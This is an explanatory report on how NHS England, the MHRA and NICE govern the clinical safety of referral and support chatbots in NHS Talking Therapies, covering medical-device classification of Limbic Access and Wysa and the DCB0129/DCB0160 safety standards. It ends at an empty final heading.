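# Clinical safety governance for chatbots deployed in NHS services

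## Chatbots in NHS services and the bodies that oversee them

A patient-facing chatbot is software that holds a typed conversation with a patient without a member of staff taking part. The National Health Service (NHS) in England uses chatbots in several places, chiefly where patients enter NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression, the national programme of psychological treatment for common mental health conditions. Clinical safety governance means identifying how the software could harm patients, reducing that risk, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitoring the software once it is live.

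Talking Therapies received 1.83 million referrals in 2023/24, according to *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), from an evaluation by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Patients can refer themselves without going through a GP, using an online form, telephone, email or a chatbot on the service's website. The chatbot takes contact details and usually asks the questionnaires the programme already requires, which are the PHQ-9 (nine questions on depression), the GAD-7 (seven on anxiety) and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how much a person's difficulties interfere with daily life.

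Other chatbots support people who are waiting for treatment or are between sessions. The company Wysa offers people who complete a referral a year's use of an app with an AI coach and self-help exercises, if the local service wants it. AskFirst, from the company Sensely, checks symptoms and directs people to services such as Talking Therapies. The NHS's own 111 online symptom checker has a related role for people in crisis, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services*. The same answer says that patients receive 7% of Talking Therapies treatments through digital therapy tools, a category wider than chatbots.

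### The two referral chatbots

Limbic Access is the more widely used of the two chatbots that NICE has recommended for self-referral. About 40% of Talking Therapies services had it by July 2025, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). It collects eligibility details, contact details, demographics, symptoms and the questionnaire scores, and it can add screening questions for particular disorders. It uses these to produce a report for the clinician with a summary of concerns, a risk level, clinical notes and a predicted diagnosis. Its supplier, Limbic, said in a comment printed in NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments* that more than 420,000 patients had used it.

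Wysa Digital Referral Assistant first takes the referral details. Once the service has accepted the referral, the assistant asks the clinical questions, with mindfulness exercises along the way. Its report summarises the answers against criteria that each service sets. It also flags some people for review, which means marking their conversation or referral for staff to look at. NICE describes the assistant as live in "several" services, which the consultation papers say include Dorset, Coventry and Warwickshire, and Lancashire and South Cumbria.

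NICE allowed the NHS to use both tools for three years while the companies gather better evidence. Its committee called the tools low risk, reasoning that a clinician still makes the assessment and that patients can still refer themselves by other routes. This reasoning depends on how the tools are supposed to fit into a service. The University of Liverpool team that reviewed the evidence for NICE found none that quantified harm, and most of the evidence it did find came from the suppliers or from authors affiliated with them.

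### Scripted, classifier-based and generative chatbots

People use the word "chatbot" for software of quite different construction, and the construction determines how it goes wrong.

A scripted chatbot follows a pre-written tree of questions. Before January 2023, Limbic Access was close to this because it contained no machine learning and asked pre-set clinical questions. A script fails on inputs its writers did not anticipate. For example, if it looks for risk by matching phrases, it will miss a misspelling or euphemism that is not on its list. But it fails the same way every time, so a tester who finds a gap can fix it and check that it stays fixed.

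A classifier-based chatbot adds a model that has learned from examples to sort answers or free text into categories. The current version of Limbic Access uses one to predict a patient's likely problem and choose further questionnaires. Wysa's tool combines phrase matching with language processing to look for signs of self-harm or domestic violence in what people type. The questions the patient reads may still all be scripted. Classifiers make errors, and lowering the threshold for flagging a patient reduces the number of missed cases but sends staff more false alarms. Errors may also be more common for some groups. NICE recorded a concern that AI chatbots may misinterpret people who have English as an additional language, a problem that an average accuracy figure can hide.

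Generative chatbots use a large language model to compose their replies. They can follow unscripted conversations, but they can also give false reassurance, go along with a harmful idea, or reply differently to the same message on different days. They can also change without any action by the deploying organisation (the NHS trust or other provider that offers the chatbot to its patients). The Welsh Government's *The safe and responsible adoption of ambient voice technologies* (2025), a circular about AI note-taking tools, warns that updates to the underlying models may unintentionally introduce new functions. Test results for a chatbot that talks to distressed people therefore become weaker evidence within months.

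Many products combine the three, so it is more important for a service to know which part of the chatbot checks for danger, and how that part was built, than to have a label for the whole product.

### From the first message to the assessment

The programme's manual divides the patient's path into presentation, referral, the start of the pathway, assessment and next steps. A chatbot is used at referral, but its output affects the two stages that follow. In Surrey, for example, the Limbic chatbot appears whenever someone visits the website of Mind Matters, the local Talking Therapies service, day or night (Surrey and Borders Partnership, 2023).

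The chatbot checks early on whether the person is eligible, which depends on their age and usually on whether their GP is in the service's area. It directs anyone ineligible to another service. Limbic told NICE that its product stops a referral only because of age or GP location, although an earlier submission from the company also listed risk or crisis as a reason for sending someone elsewhere. The eligibility check is the first point at which the service could miss a patient at risk, meaning a person in danger of suicide, self-harm, abuse or harming others. With Wysa's two-stage design, a suicidal 15-year-old whom the software turns away because of age would not reach the clinical questionnaires. NICE's committee noted a lack of evidence about what happens to people referred elsewhere.

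Patients who continue reach the clinical questions. The ninth item of the PHQ-9 covers how often, over the past two weeks, the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Limbic's report gives the score on that item, any risk-related words the software detected in free text, and whether the patient said they could keep themselves safe. A referral can arrive without any of this, because Limbic counts a referral as complete even if the patient skips the clinical part, and Wysa collects it only after acceptance. Some people also stop earlier. Where Wysa's tool was the only online route, 117,416 of 128,741 referrals reached the end of the demographic questions, so roughly one in eleven did not. A person can also answer every question and still conceal the danger, or describe it in words the software does not recognise.

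The chatbot then writes the referral into the service's electronic record. What happens next varies by area, and experts described three arrangements to the Liverpool team. In some services, a health professional reads the referral and judges risk before anyone books an appointment. In others, an administrator checks it and passes on anything alarming. Elsewhere, staff invite the patient to book and first check risk during the assessment. The usefulness of a flag raised at eleven at night therefore differs greatly between services. A flag protects the patient only if the service has an escalation pathway, meaning agreed steps, with named roles and time limits, that lead to someone contacting the patient.

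Sources disagree about how much a service should know about risk when it screens referrals. The Liverpool team wrote that services always prioritise risk and safeguarding at this stage. NHS England objected to similar wording in NICE's draft, saying that most of the relevant information is unlikely to be available before the assessment, and NICE removed the sentence. NHS England's point applies reasonably well to a short paper form but less well to a chatbot, because a service whose chatbot asks about suicidal thoughts may hold the answer for weeks before a clinician speaks to the patient.

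The wait for an assessment is itself a hazard. In a NICE survey of 433 people who had used Talking Therapies, 64% had waited less than three months for an assessment, so up to 36% may have waited longer. Services should repeat the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 if more than two weeks have passed since the patient first completed them, but they do this at the assessment. If a patient's condition worsens in the third week, the record still shows the original answers until then.

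The assessment usually takes place by telephone and lasts 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician verifies the referral information, asks the manual's screening questions, discusses the problem, and draws up a treatment and safety plan. The clinician can still notice a danger that the software missed, unless they rely too heavily on the chatbot's summary. Clinical and patient experts told NICE that some algorithms may present information selectively and so lead the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis. Presumably, this could also lead the clinician to misjudge risk. NICE also understood that some areas were using digital tools to send people into digital therapy without an assessment, which breaches the manual and removes this last human check.

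Missed risk, then, covers two failures: the chatbot does not flag a patient at risk, or it does and nobody acts in time.

### Who oversees what

NHS England leads the health service in England and publishes the service's clinical safety standards and the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the checklist for buying digital products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices across the UK, including software that counts as a medical device. The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects the organisations that provide care in England. NICE evaluates whether a technology works and is worth its cost, and issues guidance to the NHS.

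None of the four bodies examines every aspect of a chatbot. When Limbic challenged the device class of Wysa's product during the consultation, NICE replied that judging regulatory status was outside its remit and referred the question to the MHRA, which confirmed the class. The two bodies also work together on digital mental health technology, and the MHRA (2026) reported in June that their joint programme is moving into a phase that covers AI.

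### The two safety standards

Two NHS England standards set out how organisations must manage the risks that health software poses to patients. DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software (the supplier), and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, when NHS England extended them to medical devices. Each standard requires a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes this officer as a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. Each standard also requires a hazard log, which records every potential source of harm with its causes and controls, and a clinical safety case report, which presents the argument and evidence that the software is safe for a given use. The supplier does this work for the product and passes the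 results to the deploying organisation, which repeats the work for its own setting because a chatbot that is safe in a service with a duty clinician may not be safe in one without.

The 2018 versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 predate generative chatbots, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, but the 2018 versions apply until a revision is published.

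"Risk" has two meanings in this work that are easily confused. Clinical risk is a rating of a hazard that combines the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood, and residual clinical risk is what remains after controls are in place. "Risk" can also mean the danger a patient is in, such as the risk of suicide. Limbic's report gives a risk level for the patient, while the hazard log gives one for something the software might do, so neither can be used in place of the other. A chatbot with a low residual clinical risk will still encounter suicidal patients every week, and the rating is a judgement that it will seldom fail them. The number of patients affected by a rare fault also depends on how many use the chatbot. A fault in one referral in 10,000 (an invented rate) would have affected 42 of Limbic's 420,000 patients.

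### Outside England

Both standards are mandatory only in England, but medical device law also applies in the rest of the UK. In Wales, NHS Wales' *Clinical Principles* cite DCB0129 and DCB0160 and list a Welsh equivalent as still to be confirmed. The Welsh circular on note-taking tools requires a clinical safety officer's approval before use, but it does not cover chatbots that take referrals. Scottish health boards fall outside the Act under which NHS England publishes the standards, but the MHRA's device rules apply to the products they use. IPEM's *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024) points out that Northern Ireland follows the European Union's medical device regulations. A supplier that sells the same chatbot there and in England must therefore meet two sets of device rules.

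## Deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device, and in which class

Medical device law applies to a chatbot only if it counts as a medical device, and its class then determines whether anyone outside the company examines it before patients use it. The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance developed with NICE, explains how to decide both. Version 1.3, published in July 2026, changed only the wording of an example about AI note-taking, so the parts relevant to intake chatbots are more than a year old.

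Both decisions start from the intended purpose, which is what the supplier says the product is for in its labelling, instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppliers write these documents, so they have a good deal of influence over the outcome. But the MHRA considers more than the wording, and suggests checking what typical users understand the product to do and monitoring how people use it.

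### Medical purpose

The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a device by the purpose its maker intends, and the listed purposes include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating and alleviating disease. For mental health software to have a medical purpose, the MHRA requires it to perform a clinical task, such as monitoring, on a clinical target, meaning a condition or its symptoms. An app that tracks anxiety levels over time therefore has a medical purpose, but one that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not, because it isn't monitoring a condition.

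Most of what an intake chatbot does appears in the MHRA's examples of clinical tasks. The MHRA lists triage, screening, risk assessment, calculating scores and supporting clinical decisions under diagnosis, and detecting, flagging, indicating severity and prioritising under monitoring. It counts any product intended as part of the broad process of managing mental ill health, which begins before a clinician names a disorder. A chatbot that marks one referral urgent and another routine affects how soon each person gets help, so its mistakes can cause harm even if it never mentions a diagnosis.

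The clinical target does not have to appear under its medical name either. A product for "low mood" has a medical purpose if people with diagnosable depression could be among its users, and so does one that predicts relapse or crisis without reference to any particular disorder. The MHRA lists three signs that a product is meant for people at this level:

- The supplier's materials point that way.
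- The product includes a standard questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 and lets people continue whatever they score.
- An NHS service uses or recommends it.

The last of these matters most here because it depends on the deploying organisation, not the supplier. The reasoning is presumably that an NHS therapy service exists to treat diagnosable conditions, so any software it gives its patients will reach people who have them. Software that only supports administration, such as booking an appointment or requesting a prescription, is an exception. A chatbot that took a name and phone number and offered an appointment would probably count as administrative, even on an NHS website. It is hard to see how a chatbot that also asked how often the person had felt hopeless could fall under this exception.

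### Functionality

Software must have both a medical purpose and high functionality to be a medical device, and a function with both is likely to be one. The MHRA treats four kinds of processing as low functionality: storing data unchanged, passing data on without changing or prioritising it, showing fixed content that the user selects (like a chapter of a book), and making a calculation that the user can easily verify. Anything more is high functionality, including interactive or personalised output, calculations that are hard to check, and any use of AI to process the data.

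The guidance rates 29 example functions. These are the closest to what intake and support chatbots do:

| Example function | What the software does | Functionality |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in through a fixed form | Stores name, email address and date of birth | Low |
| Sign-in through a generative chatbot | Asks for name, date of birth and symptoms, adapting its replies to the person | High |
| PHQ-9 in a fixed form | Adds up a score that the user can check | Low |
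| Set questions with a risk assessment | Gives a human coach a list of users whom an algorithm rates as high risk | High |
| Patient database with a risk rating | Combines several inputs to rank patients for review | High |
| Triage support for clinicians | Uses AI to choose relevant questions and report the likelihood of conditions | High |
| Symptom checker | Gives the user a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood | High |
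| AI coach, companion or therapist | Answers text messages and may give personalised advice | High |

In the two sign-in examples, a fixed form and a generative chatbot can collect much the same details for the same service, but they are classified differently because the chatbot composes its replies.

The MHRA rates the risk assessment example as high functionality partly because the coach has too many users to check all the algorithm's results. If the coach read every answer, the supplier could at least argue that the calculation was easy to verify. The legal status of software can therefore depend on the workload of the staff who receive its output, which a supplier may not know when it designs the product.

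The easy verification category is also narrow. The supplier must explain what the tool is for, its limitations, how it works, and how the developers validated it. It must also present the result so that the user can check it, and say where to get more information. User studies must then show that typical users, in realistic conditions, can reliably spot a wrong score without even a calculator. The category exists only for suppliers seeking the UKCA mark, the British certification mark, and not for those seeking the CE mark, the European Union's equivalent.

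The MHRA's model example is a PHQ-9 that displays each answer, its points, the total and a table of what the total means, so a patient can check the arithmetic. But suppose a patient answers the ninth question by reporting thoughts of being better off dead nearly every day, and answers "not at all" to the other eight. Their total is 3, which the table labels "no depression". A low-functionality questionnaire can therefore work as designed and still reassure a patient at risk, unless somebody reads the ninth answer separately.

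A chatbot may contain several of these functions, and suppliers can choose whether to have the qualifying modules regulated separately or the whole product regulated together. A chatbot advertised as "certified" may therefore have a certificate that covers its triage module but not the conversation around it. A deploying organisation needs to ask which modules the certificate covers. In either case, the MHRA expects the supplier to have evidence that the combination is safe and works as intended.

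### Classes in Great Britain and Northern Ireland

Medical devices are classed by risk, from Class I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. In Great Britain the classification rules come from a 1993 EU directive, which was not written with chatbots in mind. Rule 9 covers devices that treat patients by administering energy. Rule 10 places diagnostic devices in Class IIa if they allow "direct diagnosis" or the monitoring of vital physiological processes such as breathing. Rule 12 places all other powered devices in Class I.

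A chatbot's class depends largely on the meaning of direct diagnosis. The MHRA considers a product to allow direct diagnosis if it gives the diagnosis by itself, if it provides decisive information for making one, or if the supplier claims that it can perform or support a clinician's diagnostic tasks. If members of the public use the product, even an indicative diagnosis may count.

"Decisive" is hard to interpret. The MHRA illustrates it with software that summarises patient information and reports probabilities of mental health conditions. Staff rely on the output to make indicative diagnoses, triage patients and allocate treatment, and the software shortens assessments, so it belongs in Class IIa. A supplier who believes that clinicians do not rely on similar software in this way can put it in Class I, but must first gather evidence of this and must keep monitoring use after launch. The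 MHRA suggests designing the product to collect this evidence, for example by having clinicians note what other information they used and flagging when they went against the software's output.

Northern Ireland follows the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Under Rule 11 of that regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions starts in Class IIa. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The MHRA concludes that almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least Class IIa there. Read literally, the rule might put software that flags suicide risk in a higher class, because a wrong decision about a suicidal patient can end in death. The MHRA does not address that possibility, and a supplier entering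 the Northern Irish market would have to argue the point with its certifying body.

This difference matters to buyers in England because Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark. A Class IIa certificate under the newer EU rules may reflect only Rule 11's low threshold, whereas a UKCA Class IIa certificate for a chatbot suggests it has a diagnostic role. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that Rule 11's broad wording has often pushed software into Class IIa or IIb. A service comparing two products needs to know which mark each class belongs to before it treats the higher class as more demanding.

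### Why Limbic Access and Wysa's assistant have different classes

The two referral chatbots that NICE recommended do much the same job, but Limbic Access is Class IIa and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant is Class I. Both have UKCA marks, so the type of mark does not explain the difference. NICE records the classes without giving a reason, but the suppliers' descriptions of their products suggest one.

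Limbic's report includes diagnosis predictors. The product can also use questionnaires for particular anxiety disorders to suggest problem descriptors, the labels services use for a patient's main problem. Limbic's entry in G-Cloud, the government's catalogue of cloud software, advertises help with clinical decision-making and 93% accuracy in identifying presenting problems. Any of these features or claims could mean that a product counts as providing direct diagnosis under the MHRA's interpretation, either because clinicians rely on the predictions or because the supplier claims to support their diagnostic work.

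According to the intended use statement in Wysa's *FAQs*, the assistant collects and transfers information that the service has chosen, uses "transparent conditional logic" to shorten the list of questions, and raises flags to show clinicians where to look first. The statement adds that the assistant does not suggest potential diagnoses or replace clinical judgement. If this is accurate, Rule 10 does not apply and the product falls into Class I by default. The MHRA confirmed that class after Limbic challenged it.

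The most likely explanation is therefore that Limbic predicts disorders and Wysa does not. This is an inference, but it is supported by the MHRA's Class IIa example, an unnamed product that shortens assessments and reduces the number of patients who have to change treatment. In Limbic's certification announcement, *AI mental health chatbot that predicts disorders becomes first in world*, Carrington (2023) reported a 23.5% reduction in assessment time and 45% fewer changes in treatment.

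The use of AI probably does not explain the difference. Both suppliers describe their chatbots as AI, and Wysa's chatbot relies partly on language processing to look for signs of self-harm in free text. In Great Britain, the use of AI is a factor in deciding whether software is a medical device, but the classification rules do not mention it.

Looking for patients at risk does not seem to put a chatbot in Class IIa either. Limbic's G-Cloud entry lists "risk stratification" and the prioritising of high-risk patients among its selling points, but Wysa's product also flags patients at risk and is in Class I. The MHRA confirmed Wysa's class, which suggests that the agency does not count flags like Wysa's as support for diagnosis, although one could argue that assessing suicide risk supports a clinician's diagnostic work and so belongs in Class IIa. If so, a chatbot that suggests whether a patient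 has panic disorder or social anxiety gets more scrutiny under British rules than one that only looks for suicidal patients, even though a mistake by the second could be far more serious.

A service's own decisions could also call the Class I status into question. If a service set the criteria for Wysa's report to sort patients by probable disorder, and its staff came to rely on the result when choosing treatment, the product would resemble the MHRA's Class IIa example in that service, regardless of its intended use statement. A deploying organisation that wants to change the criteria should ask the supplier whether the new criteria still fit the intended purpose.

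Even a product's stated purpose can vary between documents. The *FAQs* on Wysa's website include children aged 5 to 15 among the intended users, with parental support where required, while its *FAQs* for patients of a Teesside service limit the assistant to people aged 16 or older. The two may describe different versions of the product. The MHRA holds suppliers responsible for stating the purpose consistently, and a service that accepts younger patients would need to know which statement applies to the software it has bought.

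NICE has not recommended some of the functions that probably put Limbic Access in the higher Class IIa. It left diagnosis and problem descriptors out of its evaluation because the Talking Therapies manual reserves the descriptors for a clinician-led assessment. A service that switches on suggested descriptors therefore cannot rely on NICE's guidance to support that choice, and it has to make sure that clinicians do not simply accept the suggestions.

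### Four harder cases

A web page that asks the PHQ-9 questions and sends the answers to the service as the patient typed them is not a medical device. Its use in the NHS gives it a medical purpose, but storing and passing on data counts as low functionality. The MHRA says much the same in its general software guidance about software that merely reproduces a paper document. If the page also adds up the score, it stays outside device law only if the supplier can meet all the conditions for easy verification, including user studies. Many suppliers of simple forms have probably never run such a study.

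**The same form with a suicide flag.** The page now marks any referral in which the answer to the ninth question is above zero. The rule is very simple, but the page now prioritises the data it passes on. The supplier could then argue only that staff can easily verify the flag. That argument might succeed if staff read every referral and the flag only highlights an answer already in front of them. It looks much weaker if they open the flagged referrals first and leave the others until the assessment, because then nobody is checking the referrals that the software did not flag. This is close to the MHRA's example of the coach with too many users. On that reading, the form is a medical device, most likely Class I in Great Britain and at least Class IIa in Northern Ireland.

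Suppliers have an incentive to leave the flag out, because they can avoid device law that way. But the form may well be more dangerous without it, since a disclosure of suicidal thoughts would wait in a queue with everything else. Falling outside device law is not evidence that a product is safe, so the NHS's own clinical safety standards matter even more for products like this one.

A generative support chatbot might talk to people about stress and sleep while its website says that it is only for wellbeing. The MHRA rates this kind of AI companion as high functionality, so whether it is a medical device depends on its purpose, which the "wellbeing" label alone does not determine. In a closely related example, the MHRA infers a medical purpose for a wellbeing product if its supplier suggests on social media that it reduces the risk of developing depression, or if primary care staff regularly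 recommend it to people with moderate depression. The supplier must then comply with medical device regulations, or remove the suggestions and make sure that clinicians stop recommending the product.

A Talking Therapies service that offers such a chatbot to people on its waiting list is doing what the MHRA describes. The service could turn a lawful wellbeing product into an unregulated medical device without either party noticing, so it needs to ask about the chatbot's device status before adding the link to its welcome email.

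Even if the supplier treats the chatbot as a medical device, it may not face much scrutiny. In Great Britain it appears to fall into Class I because it administers no energy and offers no diagnosis, even though it may spend hours in unscripted conversation with someone who is severely depressed. In Northern Ireland, the same product would almost certainly need outside assessment.

An NHS service's website might use a general-purpose large language model with instructions to ask new patients about their symptoms and decide who needs an urgent call. The MHRA's guidance has no example of exactly this, but under its principles the chatbot is very likely a medical device, because asking for symptoms through generative AI is high functionality and triage for an NHS service is a medical purpose. If the chatbot also tells staff which disorder a patient probably has, and they rely on that, it belongs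 in Class IIa.

The manufacturer is less obvious. The model's developer may never have intended it for diagnosis or triage. Whoever wrote the instructions and offered the result to patients gave it a medical purpose, and would therefore seem to take on a manufacturer's duties. A small software company could do this without realising it, and so could an NHS trust. However, a trust that builds a chatbot for its own patients may be able to use the health institution exemption. The MHRA updated its guidance on this exemption in 2025, according to its *Implementation of the future regulations*. Such a trust should get advice before launch, because it could be acting as both supplier and deploying organisation.

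Suppliers can put doubtful cases to the MHRA by completing a form that sets out the product's claims, target condition, intended patients, place in the care pathway, contraindications and potential harms, and lists the inputs, processing and outputs of each function. A deploying organisation could also reasonably ask for a completed copy, since a supplier that has worked out its product's class properly should be able to fill it in.

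### What each class requires and what it proves

The supplier of a Class I chatbot certifies the product itself and registers it with the MHRA. No outside organisation has to agree that the evidence is good enough or that Class I is right. For Class IIa and above, the supplier also needs approval from an approved body, an organisation appointed by the UK authorities to assess devices. (For a CE mark, the equivalent is a notified body.) Whatever the class, the MHRA expects the supplier to assess risks, gather evidence of safety and effectiveness, test usability, and monitor the product after launch. It also expects the supplier to review every change to the product and consider whether it affects the product's status or class.

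The practical difference is that someone independent has examined a Class IIa product. That is useful, but a deploying organisation should find out what they examined. Limbic Access received its certificate in January 2023. Carrington writes that SGS, which audited the product for the UKCA mark, reviewed clinical evidence from more than 60,000 referrals and compared the chatbot with telephone calls and online forms. Besides the changes in assessment time and treatment, the announcement lists 18% fewer dropouts from treatment, a 13% shorter wait for assessment and a 5% shorter wait for treatment. These results measure efficiency and whether patients reached the right treatment, but none shows how many at-risk patients the chatbot flagged or missed.

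The same caution applies to the 93% figure, which measures how accurately Limbic Access classifies the eight common disorders that Talking Therapies treats. A buyer could mistake it for a general measure of reliability, particularly since the supplier also promises in its G-Cloud entry that the chatbot will flag high-risk patients. But a model can be good at telling depression from generalised anxiety and poor at recognising that someone intends to kill themselves. Suicidal thoughts can accompany any of the eight disorders, so even a perfect classification would not show which patients were in danger. A service that wants to know how well the chatbot detects risk has to ask the supplier for that figure separately, and ask how it was tested.

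Certification did not establish effectiveness either. Two and a half years after SGS's review, NICE still asked for evidence on the quality of the information both chatbots collect and on how they affect clinical decisions. The Class IIa product had to meet the same conditions as the Class I product, including DTAC approval.

Class I status proves even less, because it means only that the supplier has judged its product to be a low-risk device and declared that it complies with the law. That judgement may be sound, and the MHRA has confirmed Wysa's class, but confirming a class is not the same as reviewing the evidence that the product works. A deploying organisation also cannot learn anything about its own escalation pathway from the class.

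### Planned changes to the rules

The MHRA intends to replace the British classification rules, but the current draft would do little to move chatbots into a higher class. The agency published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 in May. Law firms expected the government to adopt them in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027. Hill (2026) expects existing devices to have up to three more years to adapt (*MHRA Publishes Draft Statutory Instrument for Future Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices*).

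Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* describes the draft as closely aligned with the EU's current regulation, but software is an important exception. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), software would generally remain in Class I in Great Britain, whereas the EU rules would put it in Class IIa. A chatbot like Wysa's and the generative support chatbot described above would then probably keep their class.

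Experts told the Health Service Journal that the proposals were "a disgrace" (summarised in Patient Safety Learning, 2026). They objected that software for diagnosing a condition could face more scrutiny than software for treating one. A company could certify its own AI chatbot for people with severe mental health problems, in the same class as a walking stick. The comparison is fair under the current rules, which already have this gap. The argument for the proposals is that outside assessment takes time and money, and the MHRA presents the draft as a way to get safe and innovative devices to patients faster. That concern is reasonable for a tool that passes a questionnaire to a clinician, but much less persuasive for one that holds therapeutic conversations with nobody else present.

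The draft would do more about the "wellbeing" label. The MHRA (2026) says that manufacturers would have to align their claims about a device with its stated intended purpose. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026) adds that the legal meaning of intended purpose would expand to include promotional and sales material, and that misleading or unsubstantiated claims would become specific offences. The MHRA's guidance already takes advertising into account, so the main change would be in enforcement. A supplier would be taking a clearer legal risk if it told buyers that its chatbot treats depression while its paperwork described a lesser purpose.

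The EU may move closer to the British position. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11 so that software with limited impact on patients is not placed in a higher class than necessary. If the EU adopts the changes, some chatbots could drop to Class I in Northern Ireland too. The UK government plans to accept CE-marked devices in Great Britain indefinitely, although this still needs legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). English services would then keep receiving products that suppliers have classified under two different systems.

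The rules for deciding whether a chatbot is a device, and in which class, are not final. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September 2026, wants better ways of making both decisions, according to the health technology news site HTN. On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and NICE launched the AI in Mental Health Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which developers, regulators, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness examine how to evaluate AI products. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and says that some of these chatbots may be subject to device regulation while others may not.

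The Airlock is a way of learning how to regulate these products, and the announcement does not suggest that taking part will change a product's class or replace certification. It is part of the two bodies' joint programme, which is funded by the charity Wellcome and runs until autumn 2028. According to the MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* programme page, a British standard on designing clinical studies of these products, including how to measure safety and how long to follow patients, is also due in early 2027. The Airlock was still inviting applications at its launch, so the existing rules will apply to chatbots that services buy in the coming months.

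## What the supplier, the NHS organisation and the clinical safety officer must do

A Class I chatbot can reach patients without anyone outside the company checking it. DCB0129 and DCB0160 are meant to ensure that someone has still worked through the ways it could harm patients.

### When the standards apply

NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* sets out when the standards apply. (NHS Digital ran the health service's national technology until it became part of NHS England in 2023.) They apply to a product if public money pays for its development or use in England, it supports health or adult social care, and it influences patients' direct care in real time or close to it. A chatbot that takes Talking Therapies referrals meets all of these conditions, even if a charity or private company runs the service under an NHS contract.

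For the DCB standards to apply to a medical device, it must also work within a health IT system. NHS Digital's example is a risk calculator inside a GP's desktop software. According to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's official guide for NHS buyers, the standards do not cover standalone software devices, even if the NHS uses them. The two referral chatbots that NICE recommended write into the service's electronic record, so it seems reasonable to treat them as part of that system. It is less clear whether the standards cover a generative support chatbot that patients download and that exchanges nothing with the record. If its supplier has registered it as a Class I device, it might get neither an outside assessment nor a DCB0129 safety case.

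This is odd, because a simple web form that falls outside device law comes under the standards automatically. Products that only give wellbeing advice are also out of scope, although NHS Digital strongly recommends that their makers follow the standards anyway. A deploying organisation can avoid any dispute about scope by requiring compliance in its contract. The scope may also change, since NHS England asked in its 2026 consultation whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all.

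The standards use the word "must", but the legal duty to follow them is weaker. NHS bodies have to "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which generally means following them unless there is a good reason not to. NHS England expects to issue future versions under stronger powers. A power in force since July 2025 replaces that duty with a duty to comply, and another in force since February 2026 allows the duty to cover IT providers directly. For now, DCB0129 applies to suppliers mostly through their customers. NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* traces the obligation to a clause in DCB0160 that limits what NHS organisations may buy, and to any contract that repeats it.

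### The process that both standards share

The work starts with a clinical risk management plan. It names who does each task and sets the acceptability criteria, which are the rules for deciding how much clinical risk the organisation will tolerate. It is important to set these criteria first because a team that has already built a chatbot, or promised a launch date, will be tempted to choose a threshold that its product meets. The *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) from BSMHFT, the mental health trust for Birmingham and Solihull, also requires the plan to state when the team will review it, and the clinical safety officer to approve the plan before anyone uses it.

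The team then defines the scope and intended use, identifies hazards, rates the clinical risk of each one, and adds controls where the rating is too high. If a chatbot accepts free text, one hazard is that a patient types that they intend to kill themselves and the software doesn't flag it. A possible control is a direct question about suicide that every patient sees. The team has to verify both that the control exists and that it works. Testers might confirm that the question appears on every screen, but it wouldn't work if many patients skipped it.

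The clinical safety case report must set out the argument that the organisation has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, traces safety cases to the nuclear industry and contrasts them with approaches that assume a product is safe if it meets certain technical standards. A supplier that sends a buyer only its security certificates and accessibility results has therefore not made a safety case, although those documents are useful.

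Before release, the organisation formally reviews whether it has done everything the standard requires. It keeps all records in a clinical risk management file, with version control so that readers can tell which evidence belongs to which release. The table compares the supplier's work on a chatbot with the NHS organisation's.

| Step | Supplier (DCB0129) | Deploying organisation (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
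| Risk management plan | Covers the product and sets the supplier's acceptability criteria | Covers the deployment and sets the organisation's own criteria |
| Scope and intended use | States what the chatbot does and for whom | Defines the local users and setting (4.2.3) |
| Hazard identification | Looks for ways the design could harm patients | Looks for ways the chatbot could harm patients in this service |
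| Rating | Rates each hazard for typical use | Rates each hazard for local staffing, patients and opening hours |
| Control | Changes the design, or leaves a control to someone else (6.3.1) | Implements the controls it receives and adds its own |
| Verification | Tests the controls in the software | Tests that staff and procedures do what the case assumes |
| Safety case report | Argues that the product is safe for its intended use | Argues that the product is safe in this service |
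| Review before release | Reviews the work before customers receive the product | Reviews the work before patients use it, after which top management authorises deployment (2.2.2) |

Suppliers of medical devices usually also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It overlaps heavily with DCB0129 but covers risks to users as well as patients. The AI and Digital Regulations Service explains that ISO 14971 does not require a clinical safety officer, and that it lets the supplier keep its risk file private as long as it discloses the residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling. DCB0129 requires the supplier to share its safety case report. This is probably the most useful difference for a buyer, because a device certificate shows that a chatbot passed an assessment but not how its makers think it could fail.

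### What a supplier can know about a language model it rents

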